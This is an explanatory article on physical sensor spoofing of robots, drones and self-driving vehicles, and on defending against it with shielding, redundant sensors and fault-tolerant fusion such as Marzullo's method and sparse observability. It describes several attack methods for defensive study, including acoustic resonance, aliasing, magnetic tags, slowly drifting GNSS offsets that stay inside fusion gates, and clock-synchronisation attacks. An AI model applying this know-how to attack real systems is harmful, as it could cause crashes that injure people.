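# Protecting robots against sensor spoofing with redundant sensors, data fusion and shielding

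## What sensor spoofing is and how three defences limit it

Sensor spoofing is an attack that uses a physical signal, such as a radio wave, a laser pulse, a sound or a magnetic field, to make a sensor report a plausible but false value. Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles move according to what their sensors report, so a false reading can cause a crash, a wrong turn or a broken object. Designers have three main defences. Shielding weakens the false signal before the sensor measures it, redundancy provides more than one source for the same quantity, and sensor fusion combines several readings into one estimate so that no single reading determines it.

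Much of the recent work on sensor spoofing is published under the term embodied AI. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses that term only for agents whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting in an environment. Robotics is a wider field that also includes preprogrammed and remotely operated machines, which depend on the same sensors.

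A drone, for example, keeps itself level with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes that sense its own motion. False IMU data can destabilise the drone and bring it down, and a false satellite position inside a no-fly zone can force it to land, as Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe in *SoK*, a survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles. (The abbreviation stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label that security researchers give to surveys, and two more surveys with the same short title appear below.)

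The standard example of spoofing on the road involves lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. False laser returns can make a car detect an obstacle that does not exist and brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced this error through the car's software and found that creating a phantom object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult, much more so than creating a phantom vehicle at medium range. If the phantom vehicle persists over many frames, the tracking software treats it as moving traffic, the prediction software predicts that it will enter the car's path, and the planning software brakes.

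In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a robot arm by placing a thin magnetic tag under a label on the object it was gripping. The gripper's tactile sensor measures force from the movement of a small magnet inside a soft layer, and the tag's magnetic field distorted that measurement. Without the tag, the arm picked up and moved a small paper box in all 20 trials. When the tag raised the apparent force, the gripper stopped closing too early and dropped the box; when the tag lowered it, the gripper kept squeezing and crushed the box. The tag that raised the apparent force succeeded in more than 95% of trials when the grasp landed within 8 millimetres of the intended spot, based on 20 trials at each offset with one arm and one sensor model.

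### From a physical stimulus to a motor command

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor hardware, divides a modern sensor into a transducer, signal-conditioning circuits, a communication interface and a power supply. A drone's gyroscope has all four. Its transducer converts motion into electricity. When the drone rotates, a tiny vibrating mass shifts sideways, which changes an electrical capacitance, and this change becomes a small voltage. An amplifier then enlarges the voltage, a filter suppresses frequencies outside the useful range, and a digitiser (an analogue-to-digital converter) samples the result at fixed intervals and turns it into numbers.

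The numbers travel over a short data link to the flight computer. Software there combines them with other readings into a state estimate, the current best estimate of the drone's attitude, speed and position. The controller compares this with the attitude the drone should hold and sets the motor speeds accordingly. The motors turn the drone, and the gyroscope measures the new rotation. In PX4, a flight-control program for drones, this low-level loop runs about 400 times a second.

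A false signal can enter at every analogue stage of this chain:

- **Transducer.** Sound near the natural frequency of the vibrating mass makes it resonate, and the circuit registers the movement as rotation.
- **Wiring.** Conductors ahead of the amplifier act as unintended antennas for radio waves, most strongly when their length approaches a quarter of the wavelength.
- **Amplifier.** Too strong an input drives the amplifier to its limit and clips the signal. If one side clips more than the other, the average shifts, and the sensor reports a steady value that is not there.
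- **Filter.** A real filter weakens unwanted frequencies without eliminating them, so a strong enough disturbance gets through.
- **Digitiser.** A vibration faster than half the sampling rate shows up in the numbers as a slower one, an effect called aliasing. For a signal of frequency *f* and a sampling rate *s*, the recorded frequency is |*f* − *ks*|, where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*s*. A digitiser that samples 100 times a second therefore records a vibration of 101 hertz as one of 1 hertz, slow enough to pass for real motion.
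- **Power supply.** Fluctuations on the power line can reach the amplifier and the digitiser through the cable.

The effect of a spoofed reading depends on the feedback loop. Xiao and colleagues note that closed-loop flight control tolerates most rapidly oscillating gyroscope errors, those above about 5 hertz in the case they cite. A steady error is worse because the controller tries to correct it, so a false rotation makes the controller tilt a level drone. A gyroscope also measures only the rate of turn, and the software adds up its readings to obtain an angle, so small false rates accumulate into a large false heading.

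### Jamming, tampering and adversarial objects

Jamming makes a sensor's reading unusable but doesn't let the attacker choose what the sensor reports. For example, loud ultrasound can drown out the echoes that an ultrasonic distance sensor needs. Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey because it gives the attacker little control over the robot and is usually easy to detect. A spoofed reading is harder to detect because it looks valid.

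Tampering inside the computer changes the numbers after the sensor has produced them, for instance through malware or a forged message on the data link. Cryptography can protect that link, but an encrypted link still delivers a spoofed reading, because the reading was false before it was encrypted. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that there is no way to authenticate the physical measurement itself or the analogue part of the connection.

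An adversarial object leaves the sensor's measurement correct and exploits the software that interprets it. The usual example is a printed patch on a road sign. The camera records the patch accurately, but the neural network then misclassifies the sign or misses it. Xiao and colleagues exclude such objects from their survey because the objects exploit no weakness in the sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also lists sensor attacks separately from adversarial ones. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by target, with adversarial attacks aimed at a model's predictions and spoofing at the sensor's data pipeline. It also classes adversarial attacks as digital, which fits an altered image file better than a sticker on a sign.

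The meaning of "spoofing" varies between papers, however. Xu and colleagues count stickers as "camera spoofing", so a statement about spoofing in one paper may cover attacks that another leaves out.

This difference matters for judging fusion, because researchers propose and test it as a defence against both kinds of attack. In their vehicle survey, Zhang and colleagues discuss a physical object shaped so that the camera and lidar software both miss it, and a spoofing attack that sends false returns only to the lidar, placed so that the lidar determines the fused result. A good result against one kind of attack does not show that fusion works against the other. A patch leaves the sensor readings accurate, so a better-trained network could in principle interpret them correctly, whereas spoofing removes or replaces some of the true data before the network receives it. Tests of either kind are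 scarce. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system that used fusion.

### In-band and out-of-band signals

An in-band signal is the kind a sensor is designed to measure. For example, a receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, picks up radio signals from satellites, so an attacker who transmits a forged signal of the same form is using an in-band signal. An out-of-band signal is one the sensor was not designed to measure but responds to because of how it is built. Sound that shakes a gyroscope is out-of-band, since a gyroscope is designed to measure rotation.

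Definitions of "out-of-band" differ slightly between papers. Xiao and colleagues include signals of the right kind that exceed the sensor's design range, such as light strong enough to saturate a camera. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen treat visible light aimed at a camera as in-band, and use "out-of-band" only for signals like infrared.

The distinction largely determines whether shielding can work. An enclosure can keep sound away from a gyroscope without affecting its measurement of rotation. But blocking every radio wave at satellite frequencies would also block the real satellite signals, so the defence against a forged GNSS signal has to come mostly from other methods.

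### What the attacker can usually do

Most studies assume that the attacker cannot touch the robot, change its settings or install software on it, but can alter its surroundings or send signals from outside. The attacker can often tell from the robot's behaviour whether the attack is working. Xiao and colleagues found that most studies also assume the attacker has read the documentation or examined an identical device beforehand. That is reasonable for any robot on open sale, so a defence that relies on nobody knowing which sensor the robot uses should be given little weight.

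An attacker's range is limited and depends on the signal. In the experiments collected in the same survey, sound affected motion sensors from at most 7.7 metres away, lasers affected microphones from up to 25 metres, and radio interference often worked only within 10 centimetres. Defenders also usually assume that an attacker can affect only one or a few sensors and that the rest remain reliable. This assumption has some physical basis, because different types of IMU usually have different resonant frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one may not affect another type beside it.

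Some attacks do not fit the model. The attacker in *PhantomTac* never touches the robot but needs brief access to the object that the robot will pick up, as a parcel handler might have. *SenTrojan* (2026) considers sensors that someone has altered before delivery. It describes hidden analogue circuitry that stays dormant until a particular physical signal activates it, and demonstrates the attack on 14 sensors with six working principles. A buyer who installs two sensors from the same compromised batch may therefore have the same hidden fault in both.

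### What each defence does to a false signal

Shielding acts first, using a barrier around the sensor to absorb or block part of the false signal before it reaches the transducer or the wiring. It doesn't require the robot to judge which readings to trust, and it works even when the robot has only one sensor of a given type. However, shielding adds bulk and cost, can interfere with the legitimate measurement, and works only against the signals it was designed to block.

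Redundancy adds a second measurement to compare with the first, but it does not weaken the false signal. The second measurement can come from another sensor of the same type or from a different way of measuring the same quantity. If the two disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which source is at fault. The comparison does not help if one cause corrupts both sources at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, interference on a shared power cable can reach every redundant sensor connected to it. Xiao and colleagues rate redundancy as high in cost, maintenance and burden on the rest of the system, and shielding as medium on all three.

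The robot gripper shows why the choice of second source matters. Some magnetic tactile sensors already contain several magnetometers side by side and subtract neighbouring readings. This cancels the Earth's field and the fields of nearby electronics, which are almost equal at each magnetometer. The field of a small magnet pressed against the sensor changes sharply over a few millimetres, so the subtraction leaves a remainder, which the sensor converts into force. *PhantomTac* instead proposes comparing the tactile reading with the current in the gripper's motor, which should rise when the fingers meet real resistance. A magnetic tag has no obvious way to imitate that rise, but the paper does not test the proposal.

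Data fusion combines sensor readings into one estimate. It gives each reading a weight, normally based on the reading's uncertainty, so a false value shifts the estimate only in proportion to its weight. Fusion needs redundancy because a single reading would determine the estimate by itself.

### Residual and gate

Most checks between sensors compare a sensor's reading with the value expected from the other evidence. The difference is called the residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold, called the gate, the software rejects the reading or gives it less weight.

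Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 metres per second, and the last estimate puts it 100 metres along a road. The software uses the wheel sensors to predict that the car will be at 110 metres one second later. If the GNSS receiver reports 112 metres, the residual is 2 metres, which is within a gate of 5 metres, so the software accepts the reading. If the receiver reports 140 metres, the residual is 30 metres, so the software rejects the reading and continues on the wheel sensors alone.

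When the car accepts a GNSS reading, it moves its position estimate only part of the way towards that reading. If the reading has a weight of 0.2, the 2-metre residual moves the estimate by 0.4 metres, to 110.4 metres. A Kalman filter, a widely used fusion method, recalculates this weight at every step from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the reading.

With the same numbers, an attacker who knows the gate can get past it. If the false GNSS position always lies 4 metres ahead of the prediction, every reading passes and pushes the estimate forward by 0.8 metres. Each new prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the errors add up. After ten seconds the estimate is 8 metres wrong, although no residual exceeded 4 metres. Real attacks on satellite positioning often follow this pattern, with errors that start small and grow.

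A high weight lets an attacker move the estimate faster. In the example above, a weight of 0.9 would let a single accepted residual of 4 metres move the estimate by 3.6 metres. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment on self-driving software that fused GPS, lidar and an IMU. When the lidar and the IMU were both uncertain, GPS became the dominant sensor, meaning it largely determined the fused estimate, and a spoofed GPS signal could take control of the car's estimated position.

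## How many sensors are needed to detect or correct a false one

An attacker who knows a robot's gate can keep every false reading inside it. Comparing several sensors with one another gives guarantees that hold even against such an attacker, as long as the number of false sensors does not exceed a limit. That limit depends on whether the robot has to detect an attack or correct it. Correction takes more sensors because the robot has to recover the true value, not just notice that the readings cannot all be true.

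### Several readings of one quantity

Suppose two noise-free sensors measure the distance to the car ahead, and one reports 20 metres while the other reports 35. If a third sensor also reports 20 metres and at most one of the three is false, the sensor reporting 35 must be the false one, because a true distance of 35 metres would mean that two sensors were false.

Yang and Lv (2021) prove in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a car in a line of cars following each other can recover the true distance only if fewer than half of its distance sensors are false. If half or more are false, they can all report the same wrong distance and match or outnumber the correct sensors. Detection requires only one correct sensor, because its reading will differ from any wrong distance the others report. Detecting one false sensor therefore takes two sensors in total,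 and correcting it takes three. For two false sensors, the totals are three and five.

Real sensors never agree exactly, so Yang and Lv's algorithm selects the group whose readings agree best. If *q* of *N* sensors may be false, it averages the readings in every group of *N* − *q* sensors, finds the reading in each group furthest from that average, and keeps the group where this gap is smallest. The error of the result never exceeds three times the largest noise on any sensor.

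If the true distance is 20 metres and two correctly working sensors read 20.3 and 19.8, the largest noise is 0.3 metres. When a spoofed third sensor reads 35, the algorithm keeps the two correct sensors' readings and reports their average, 20.05. When the spoofed sensor reads 20.7, its reading is closer to 20.3 than 19.8 is, so the algorithm keeps 20.3 and 20.7 and reports 20.5. That error of 0.5 metres is still within the guaranteed 0.9.

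### Marzullo's interval fusion

A sensor can also supply a range of possible values. A speed sensor that reads 10.0 metres per second and is accurate to within 0.2 gives the interval [9.8, 10.2]. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) developed a method to fuse such intervals for computers that control physical processes, such as those in a chemical reactor. He calls a sensor correct if its interval contains the true value. The method takes as input *n* intervals and *f*, the maximum number of false sensors the designer wants to tolerate.

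1. Turn each reading into an interval wide enough to cover the sensor's error and any change since the moment of measurement.
2. Sort the end points of all the intervals and count, from the lowest upwards, how many intervals cover each point.
3. Find the lowest point that at least *n* − *f* intervals cover.
4. Find the highest point that at least *n* − *f* intervals cover. The fused interval runs from the lowest point to the highest.

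At least *n* − *f* sensors are honest, and their intervals all contain the true value, so the fused interval must contain it too. Rushby (2002) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*.

A fused interval is only useful if it is narrow, and its width depends on *f*. If *f* is less than a third of *n*, the fused interval is no wider than the interval of some honest sensor. If *f* is at least a third but less than half, it is no wider than the interval of some sensor, which may be a false one. If *f* is half or more, the fused interval's width has no limit, and Ivanov, Pajic and Lee add in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* that the interval may miss the true value, which happens when more sensors are false than the designer allowed for.

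Suppose a robot moves at 10.0 metres per second and has three speed sensors, of which at most one is false. Two correct sensors give the intervals [9.8, 10.2] and [9.9, 10.5], and the method finds the points that at least two intervals cover. If the third sensor gives the false interval [14, 15], which overlaps neither of the others, the fused interval is [9.9, 10.2]. Under Marzullo's test for false sensors, an interval that does not overlap the fused interval cannot contain the true value, so the robot can discard [14, 15].

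Now let the false interval be [10.1, 10.9]. It excludes the true speed but overlaps the second honest interval up to 10.5. The fused interval grows to [9.9, 10.5], twice as wide as before, and a controller that uses the midpoint would take the speed to be 10.2 instead of 10.05. All three intervals overlap the fused interval, so the test does not detect the false one and the robot has no reason to discard it. The small error therefore does more harm than the large one.

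The harm is still limited, because when fewer than half of the sensors are false, each end of the fused interval lies inside at least one honest interval. In this example, the attacker cannot push the result outside [9.8, 10.5] with any false interval.

A false sensor that exaggerates its uncertainty can reach that limit. If the third sensor reports [9, 11.5], the fused interval becomes [9.8, 10.5], which is wider than either honest interval. Marzullo therefore requires four sensors to tolerate one false sensor of this kind. Three are enough to keep the fused interval within a known width if the controller sets each interval's width from the sensor's specification and ignores the accuracy the sensor reports.

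Marzullo's result can also change abruptly. As the false interval slides upwards, the upper end of the fused interval stays at 10.5 until the false interval no longer overlaps the second honest one, and then drops to 10.2. Rushby generally prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result. This smoothness matters when a motor controller acts directly on the fused value.

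The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, published in 1996, extends the idea to several computers that each fuse the readings and should reach similar answers. It keeps every region that at least *n* − *f* intervals cover and averages their midpoints, giving more weight to regions that more intervals cover. With the false interval [10.1, 10.9], it would estimate the speed at about 10.16. According to Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, the computers agree more closely in the worst case than they would using Marzullo's method. They also propose a more general version and prove that it is the most accurate under certain statistical assumptions. One of these is that false readings are independent of the true value, which does not hold if an attacker keeps a false reading close to the truth.

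### Which sensor an attacker gains most from

In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee tested Marzullo's method against an attacker who knows the algorithm and wants to widen the fused interval without being detected. They found that attacking the least precise sensors gains nothing in the worst case, because those sensors' intervals are wide even without an attack. The attacker can always reach the worst case by taking over the most precise sensors and moving a narrow interval, which should have closely bounded the true value, to the far end of a wide, correct one. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that designers should protect the most precise sensors first.

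The method was tested on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle. At 10 miles per hour, its speed intervals were 0.2 miles per hour wide for each wheel encoder, 1 for GPS and 2 for the camera, so the wheel encoders need the most protection.

The order in which sensors transmit also matters if the attacker can read the other sensors' messages before sending a false one. In a simulated convoy of three LandShark vehicles, each raised an alarm when its fused speed interval reached 0.5 miles per hour above or below the target. The attack caused no false alarms when the most precise sensors transmitted first, but in the reverse order it caused a false alarm for excessive speed in 15.29% of runs. On the real vehicle, with one encoder under attack, the fused interval averaged 0.399 metres per second wide when the most precise sensor transmitted first and 0.652 in the reverse order. This ordering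 is meant for attackers with access to the data link, since someone who shines a laser at a sensor from the roadside usually cannot read the other sensors' messages.

Past readings can narrow the result further. A vehicle that was moving at 10 metres per second a tenth of a second ago cannot be moving at 15 now. Ivanov and colleagues take each sensor's previous interval, widen it by the largest possible change in speed, and intersect it with the sensor's new interval. This step never makes the fused interval wider, and in the convoy simulation it reduced the 15.29% to 2.98%. It is valid only if the sensors that give correct readings now also gave correct readings before.

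### Sensors that measure different parts of a changing state

Most robots do not have three sensors for every quantity. They combine sensors that measure different things and rely on a model of how the robot moves. The usual model for this problem is linear:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A x*(*t*) + *B u*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

Here *x* is the state, such as position and speed, and *u* is the command to the motors. The matrix *A* describes how the state evolves, *B* how commands change it, and *C* what each sensor measures. The list *y* holds the readings, and *a* holds what the attacker adds to each one. This addition is zero for a correct sensor and can be any value for a false one.

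A state is observable if the sensor readings over a period determine it uniquely. A position sensor makes both a car's position and its speed observable, because successive positions reveal the speed. A speed sensor alone doesn't make the position observable, because the same speeds fit any starting point. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *s*-sparse observable if its state stays observable after any *s* sensors are removed. They prove that, without noise, a robot can correct *s* false sensors exactly when the system is 2*s*-sparse observable.

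The factor of two arises because two explanations of the readings must be told apart. Suppose the readings fit one state if a certain group of *s* sensors is false, and a different state if another group of *s* sensors is false. Sensors outside both groups are correct under either explanation, so their readings must fit both states. The two groups contain at most 2*s* sensors. If the remaining sensors determine the state uniquely, the two states must be the same.

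If the sensors outside some set of 2*s* do not determine the state, two different states can produce the same readings on all of them. An attacker who controls half of that set can make those *s* sensors report what they would measure in the wrong state. The readings then fit the true state if the attacked half is false, and the wrong state if the other half is false. No algorithm can tell which state is right, however much data it collects.

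To detect an attack, the robot only has to rule out that every sensor is correct. An attack on *s* sensors goes undetected if all the readings together fit a wrong state. The unattacked sensors would then fit both the true state and the wrong one, which is impossible if the state stays observable after any *s* sensors are removed. Detection therefore requires *s*-sparse observability, while correction requires 2*s*-sparse observability.

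*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates these conditions to error-correcting codes. If any two valid messages differ in at least *d* places, a receiver can detect up to *d* − 1 errors but can correct them only if there are fewer than *d*/2. With more errors than that, the damaged message may be closer to a valid message other than the one sent. For a robot, *d* is the smallest number of sensors whose readings would differ between any two states.

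These conditions also explain the limit of one half. If half of the sensors are false, 2*s* equals the total number of sensors. Removing that many leaves none to observe the state, so no method can guarantee recovery from the readings and the model alone.

### A vehicle with two sources of absolute position

A vehicle might have a GNSS receiver, lidar map-matching, wheel odometry and an IMU. Map-matching finds the vehicle's position by comparing lidar scans with a stored map, and wheel odometry measures how far the wheels have rolled. Only GNSS and map-matching give absolute position. Wheel odometry and the IMU measure motion, so their readings would be the same if the vehicle had started 30 metres further along the road.

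Removing any one sensor leaves at least one source of absolute position, so the vehicle can detect one false source. It cannot correct one, because the position would have to stay observable after the removal of any two sensors, and removing GNSS and map-matching leaves only the motion sensors. In terms of the code, the readings for two positions 30 metres apart differ in only two of the four sensors, so *d* is 2. If GNSS and map-matching are both false and agree, the vehicle cannot detect the attack.

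Suppose GNSS places the vehicle 30 metres ahead of where map-matching places it, and the gap stays constant. Wheel odometry and the IMU fit both positions equally well because they measure only motion. Having three correct sensors out of four is therefore not enough to identify the false one. A gap that changes quickly is easier to resolve, because the false source then implies a speed that does not match the wheel odometry. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the offset constant, or by changing it so slowly that the mismatch stays within the motion sensors' margin of error.

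The result is better for speed. GNSS and map-matching both give speed through successive positions, and wheel odometry measures it directly. Removing any two sensors still leaves at least one source of speed, so the vehicle can correct one false speed. A designer therefore has to count sources separately for each quantity the robot needs. A third source of absolute position, such as a camera that recognises surveyed landmarks, would allow the vehicle to correct one false position, provided that no single attack can reach two of the three sources.

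A trusted starting position can serve as the third source for a time. If the vehicle leaves a depot at a known position, dead reckoning with the wheels and the IMU gives a separate absolute position. Marzullo uses the same idea for a train that starts at a known point on a track. The control program calculates the train's expected position from its own commands and uses it to detect faulty track sensors. This calculated position is very accurate at first.

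Dead reckoning becomes less useful for settling such disagreements as its errors accumulate. If, for illustration, it drifts by at most 1% of the distance travelled, it is at most 5 metres wrong after 500 metres, which is accurate enough to settle a disagreement of 30 metres between GNSS and map-matching. After 1,500 metres it may be 15 metres wrong and could lie exactly halfway between the two positions, so from then on the position closer to it is no longer guaranteed to be the right one.

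The vehicle can restart dead reckoning whenever GNSS and map-matching agree, since at least one of them is not spoofed and the position must then be roughly right. A slow attack weakens this remedy because the spoofed source can drift to the limit of what counts as agreement. The restarted position may then lie between the two sources, at least as close to the spoofed one as to the other.

### What the guarantees assume

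All these guarantees depend on a known upper limit, *f*, on the number of false sensors, which is an assumption about the attacker that the readings cannot confirm. If two of the three speed sensors in the earlier example are false and report [14, 15] and [14.2, 15.2], Marzullo's method with *f* = 1 gives a fused interval of [14.2, 15] and flags the one correct sensor as false. A higher *f* allows for more false sensors but widens the fused interval, even when nobody attacks.

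The limit on false sensors can also apply over different lengths of time. Shoukry and Tabuada assume that the attacker has access to the same set of sensors throughout. Yang and Lv limit only the number that are false at any one moment. Their example is a laser whose beam is too narrow to affect more than one camera at once but can affect each in turn. Such an attacker stays within Yang and Lv's limit but defeats a method that relies on every currently correct sensor having been correct in the past.

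The interval methods also need a firm bound on each sensor's noise. If an uncompromised sensor exceeds its bound, its interval may miss the true value, and the sensor then counts as one of the *f* false ones. Wider intervals prevent this but let an attacker introduce larger errors. Ivanov and colleagues set the bounds for the LandShark's GPS and camera by driving the vehicle in the open and taking the largest errors they recorded. A GPS bound found that way may not hold between tall buildings, where reflected signals cause larger errors. Park, Ivanov and colleagues allow for brief faults in uncompromised sensors, and detect attacks by looking for pairs of sensors whose measurements are inconsistent in a way such faults do not explain.

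Mishra and colleagues assume that noise follows a bell curve with no firm bound, so large errors are rare but possible. With three such sensors and at most one false, their method looks for two whose readings fit the Kalman filter estimate calculated from those two. Over a long enough period, it can limit the average error to what the least informative set of uncompromised sensors would give. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because an attacker can always make a sensor useless by setting its output to zero. But a robot that has to brake within half a second may not have time to collect enough readings for this guarantee to apply.

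The model of motion must also be accurate. Shoukry and Tabuada's proof assumes linear motion with known matrices, but the motion of a vehicle that turns and skids is only approximately linear. If a wheel slips on ice, the odometry gives a distance the vehicle has not travelled, which looks like an attack on the wheel sensors. A model loose enough to tolerate the slip would also tolerate a false reading of the same size.

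Finally, searching for the false sensors can take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors of which 6 may be false, there are 38,760 possible sets of 6. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) points out that common shortcuts replace the search with an easier optimisation problem but no longer guarantee a correct answer, and it gives cases where such a shortcut produced a wrong one. The paper's own method uses a logic solver to propose which sensors are false, then checks numerically whether the remaining readings fit a single state. This method kept the guarantee and ran about ten times faster than the alternatives in simulation. A faster search would not help the vehicle with four sensors, because it has only four possibilities to check. It needs a third source of absolute position.

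## Choosing sensors that one attack cannot reach together

The guarantees in the previous section depend on how many sensors give false readings. An attacker chooses which signal to send, and if that signal reaches two sensors, a single attack makes both readings false.

Sensors that one signal can reach together count as one source. If two of three speed sensors share a weakness, the vehicle has only two sources, which is enough to detect an attack but not to correct it. The software must also treat the two vulnerable sensors as one source. If it gives every sensor one vote, the two vulnerable sensors outvote the correct one during an attack, and the vehicle follows the false speed without raising an alarm.

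### Listing what the sensors share

A designer can find such groups by listing everything each sensor's reading depends on and marking the entries that appear more than once. The table shows this list for the vehicle from the previous section, with a landmark camera as the third source of position. The wiring is invented for illustration.

| Dependency | GNSS receiver | Lidar map-matching | Landmark camera | Shared by |
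|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Satellite radio signals | Reflected laser pulses | Ambient light | None |
| Frequency response | Microwave radio | Near infrared | Visible light, some near infrared | Lidar and camera, in part |
| Supply line | Line A | Line B | Line B | Lidar and camera |
| Data bus | Serial link | Ethernet | Ethernet | Lidar and camera |
| Clock | Satellite time | Network clock | Network clock | Lidar and camera |
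| Mounting place | Rear of roof | Front of roof | Behind windscreen | None |
| Map | None | Stored map | Same stored map | Lidar and camera |
| Calibration | Antenna position | Lidar position and angle | Camera angle, measured against the lidar | Lidar and camera |

The lidar and the camera work on different physical principles, but they share five other entries completely. If every landmark in the stored map lies 5 metres too far east, both place the vehicle 5 metres too far east and outvote the correct GNSS position. Giving the camera its own supply line would not prevent this error. The designer has to separate every shared entry that an attack or a fault could affect before counting the two as independent.

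Some entry points are harder to reach than others. An attacker at the roadside can send interference into a cable but normally cannot edit a stored map. For each shared entry point within reach, the designer checks whether the robot could still determine the measured quantity without any of the sensors that depend on that point. If it could, the robot can detect an attack there. To correct an attack through any single entry point, the robot must be able to determine the quantity without the sensors that depend on any two of these points.

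Calibration drift is easy to overlook because it causes errors even when every sensor works correctly. Bulusu (2025), in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that it makes fusion software misinterpret accurate readings from different kinds of sensor. All the sensors also depend on the same fusion software. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that few examined this layer.

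### Sound and supply lines

The resonant frequency of an inertial chip depends on the chip's vibrating mass and the stiffness of its suspension. Chips of the same model therefore resonate at nearly the same frequency, and one tone can disturb all of them. An attacker usually needs a second tone to disturb a different model as well, which makes the attack harder but not impossible.

Chips of the same model can turn the same sound into different false readings, because small differences in sampling rate change the result of aliasing. A digitiser that samples exactly 100 times a second records a 5,000-hertz vibration as a steady error, since 5,000 is a whole multiple of 100. One that samples 100.1 times a second records it as a 5-hertz oscillation. The two readings disagree, which may reveal the attack, but neither is correct. A designer should not rely on such differences, because they come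 from chance variations in manufacturing.

Interference on a shared power supply can reach the electronics of sensors that measure different things, such as a gyroscope and a magnetometer. Replacing one of them with a different model does not solve this problem. In one attack that Xiao and colleagues cite, electromagnetic interference on a power cable made a touchscreen register touches that never happened.

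Separate voltage regulators help less than separate batteries, because interference on the cable that feeds the regulators still reaches both sensors. Two different sensors will probably produce different errors, so comparing their readings may reveal the interference. But the robot then has no correct reading to fall back on, so its power supply needs filtering even with redundant sensors.

### A shared clock

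Fusion software matches camera images to lidar scans by their timestamps, so that it combines data from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the images and scans are genuine but the timestamps are wrong. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through a compromised entertainment system. This is tampering rather than sensor spoofing, but it defeats the same comparison between sensors.

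The computers in many vehicles synchronise their clocks through a protocol that has no built-in way to authenticate the reference clock. Shahriar and colleagues built a test network of four small computers, one controlled by the attacker, and replayed recorded camera and lidar data at about ten frames a second. The fusion software paired an image with a scan if their timestamps differed by at most 0.1 seconds. After the attacker's computer became the reference clock and shifted the time, the software paired images and scans actually captured more than 0.1 seconds apart.

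In tests on recorded data, delaying the lidar by one frame, or about a tenth of a second, cut the mean average precision of an object detector called MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. This score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed, invented and misplaced objects. Delaying the camera made almost no difference. If a car approaches at 15 metres per second, a lidar scan that is a tenth of a second old puts it 1.5 metres from its true position.

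The more advanced detector BEVFusion also depended mainly on the lidar. Its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the lidar data was one frame late, and to 9.6 when data from both sensors was one frame late. Late camera data alone reduced the score by only 7.4%. In both detectors, on-time camera data could not make up for late lidar data.

A program that tracks cars from frame to frame depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. Accuracy fell by only 1.4% when both sensors were late by the same five frames, but by 60.5% when their delays varied at random by up to five frames. The mismatch between the sensors therefore harmed tracking far more than the delay did.

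Shahriar and colleagues also tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in simulation, this time with an attacker who sent old lidar scans with new timestamps. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test a real vehicle, where irregular network delays might make the timing harder to control. They also used the detectors' published training, so the results do not show how well a detector trained on mistimed data would cope.

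Shahriar and colleagues suggest defending with cryptographically signed timestamps, several independent time sources, and checks against the IMU and wheel odometry. They tested a detector that looks for mismatches between the contents of successive images and scans. On two datasets, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 for constant delays but 0.92 and 0.88 for random ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of normal and attacked data. They warn that the detector may fail against an adaptive attacker.

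GNSS is one of the time sources they suggest, but it should not be the only one. If the vehicle in the table set its network clock by GNSS alone, a forged satellite signal could change the time as well as the position. All three position sources would then depend on the same radio signal.

### Why failure rates mislead

Reliability engineers estimate how much a shared cause matters by splitting each sensor's failure probability into a separate part and a shared part. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A two-of-three vote fails if at least two are false, which has a probability of

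3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Now suppose that a tenth of the 0.01 comes from a cause that affects all three sensors at once. Each sensor then fails independently with a probability of 0.009, and these independent failures defeat the vote with a probability of about 0.00024. The shared cause adds 0.001, for a total of about 0.0012. The vote fails about four times as often as before, although each sensor is just as reliable.

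Adding sensors of the same kind barely helps. Five sensors with a three-of-five vote would only reduce the 0.0012 to about 0.0010, because the shared cause still affects all five. Keeping three sensors and halving the shared part would reduce the 0.0012 to about 0.0008.

These calculations assume that causes occur by chance, but an attacker chooses the cause. The 0.001 might be the probability that a nearby machine happens to make a sound at the chips' resonant frequency. An attacker makes that sound on purpose, so the relevant probability is that of the attack working once someone tries it, which may be close to 1.

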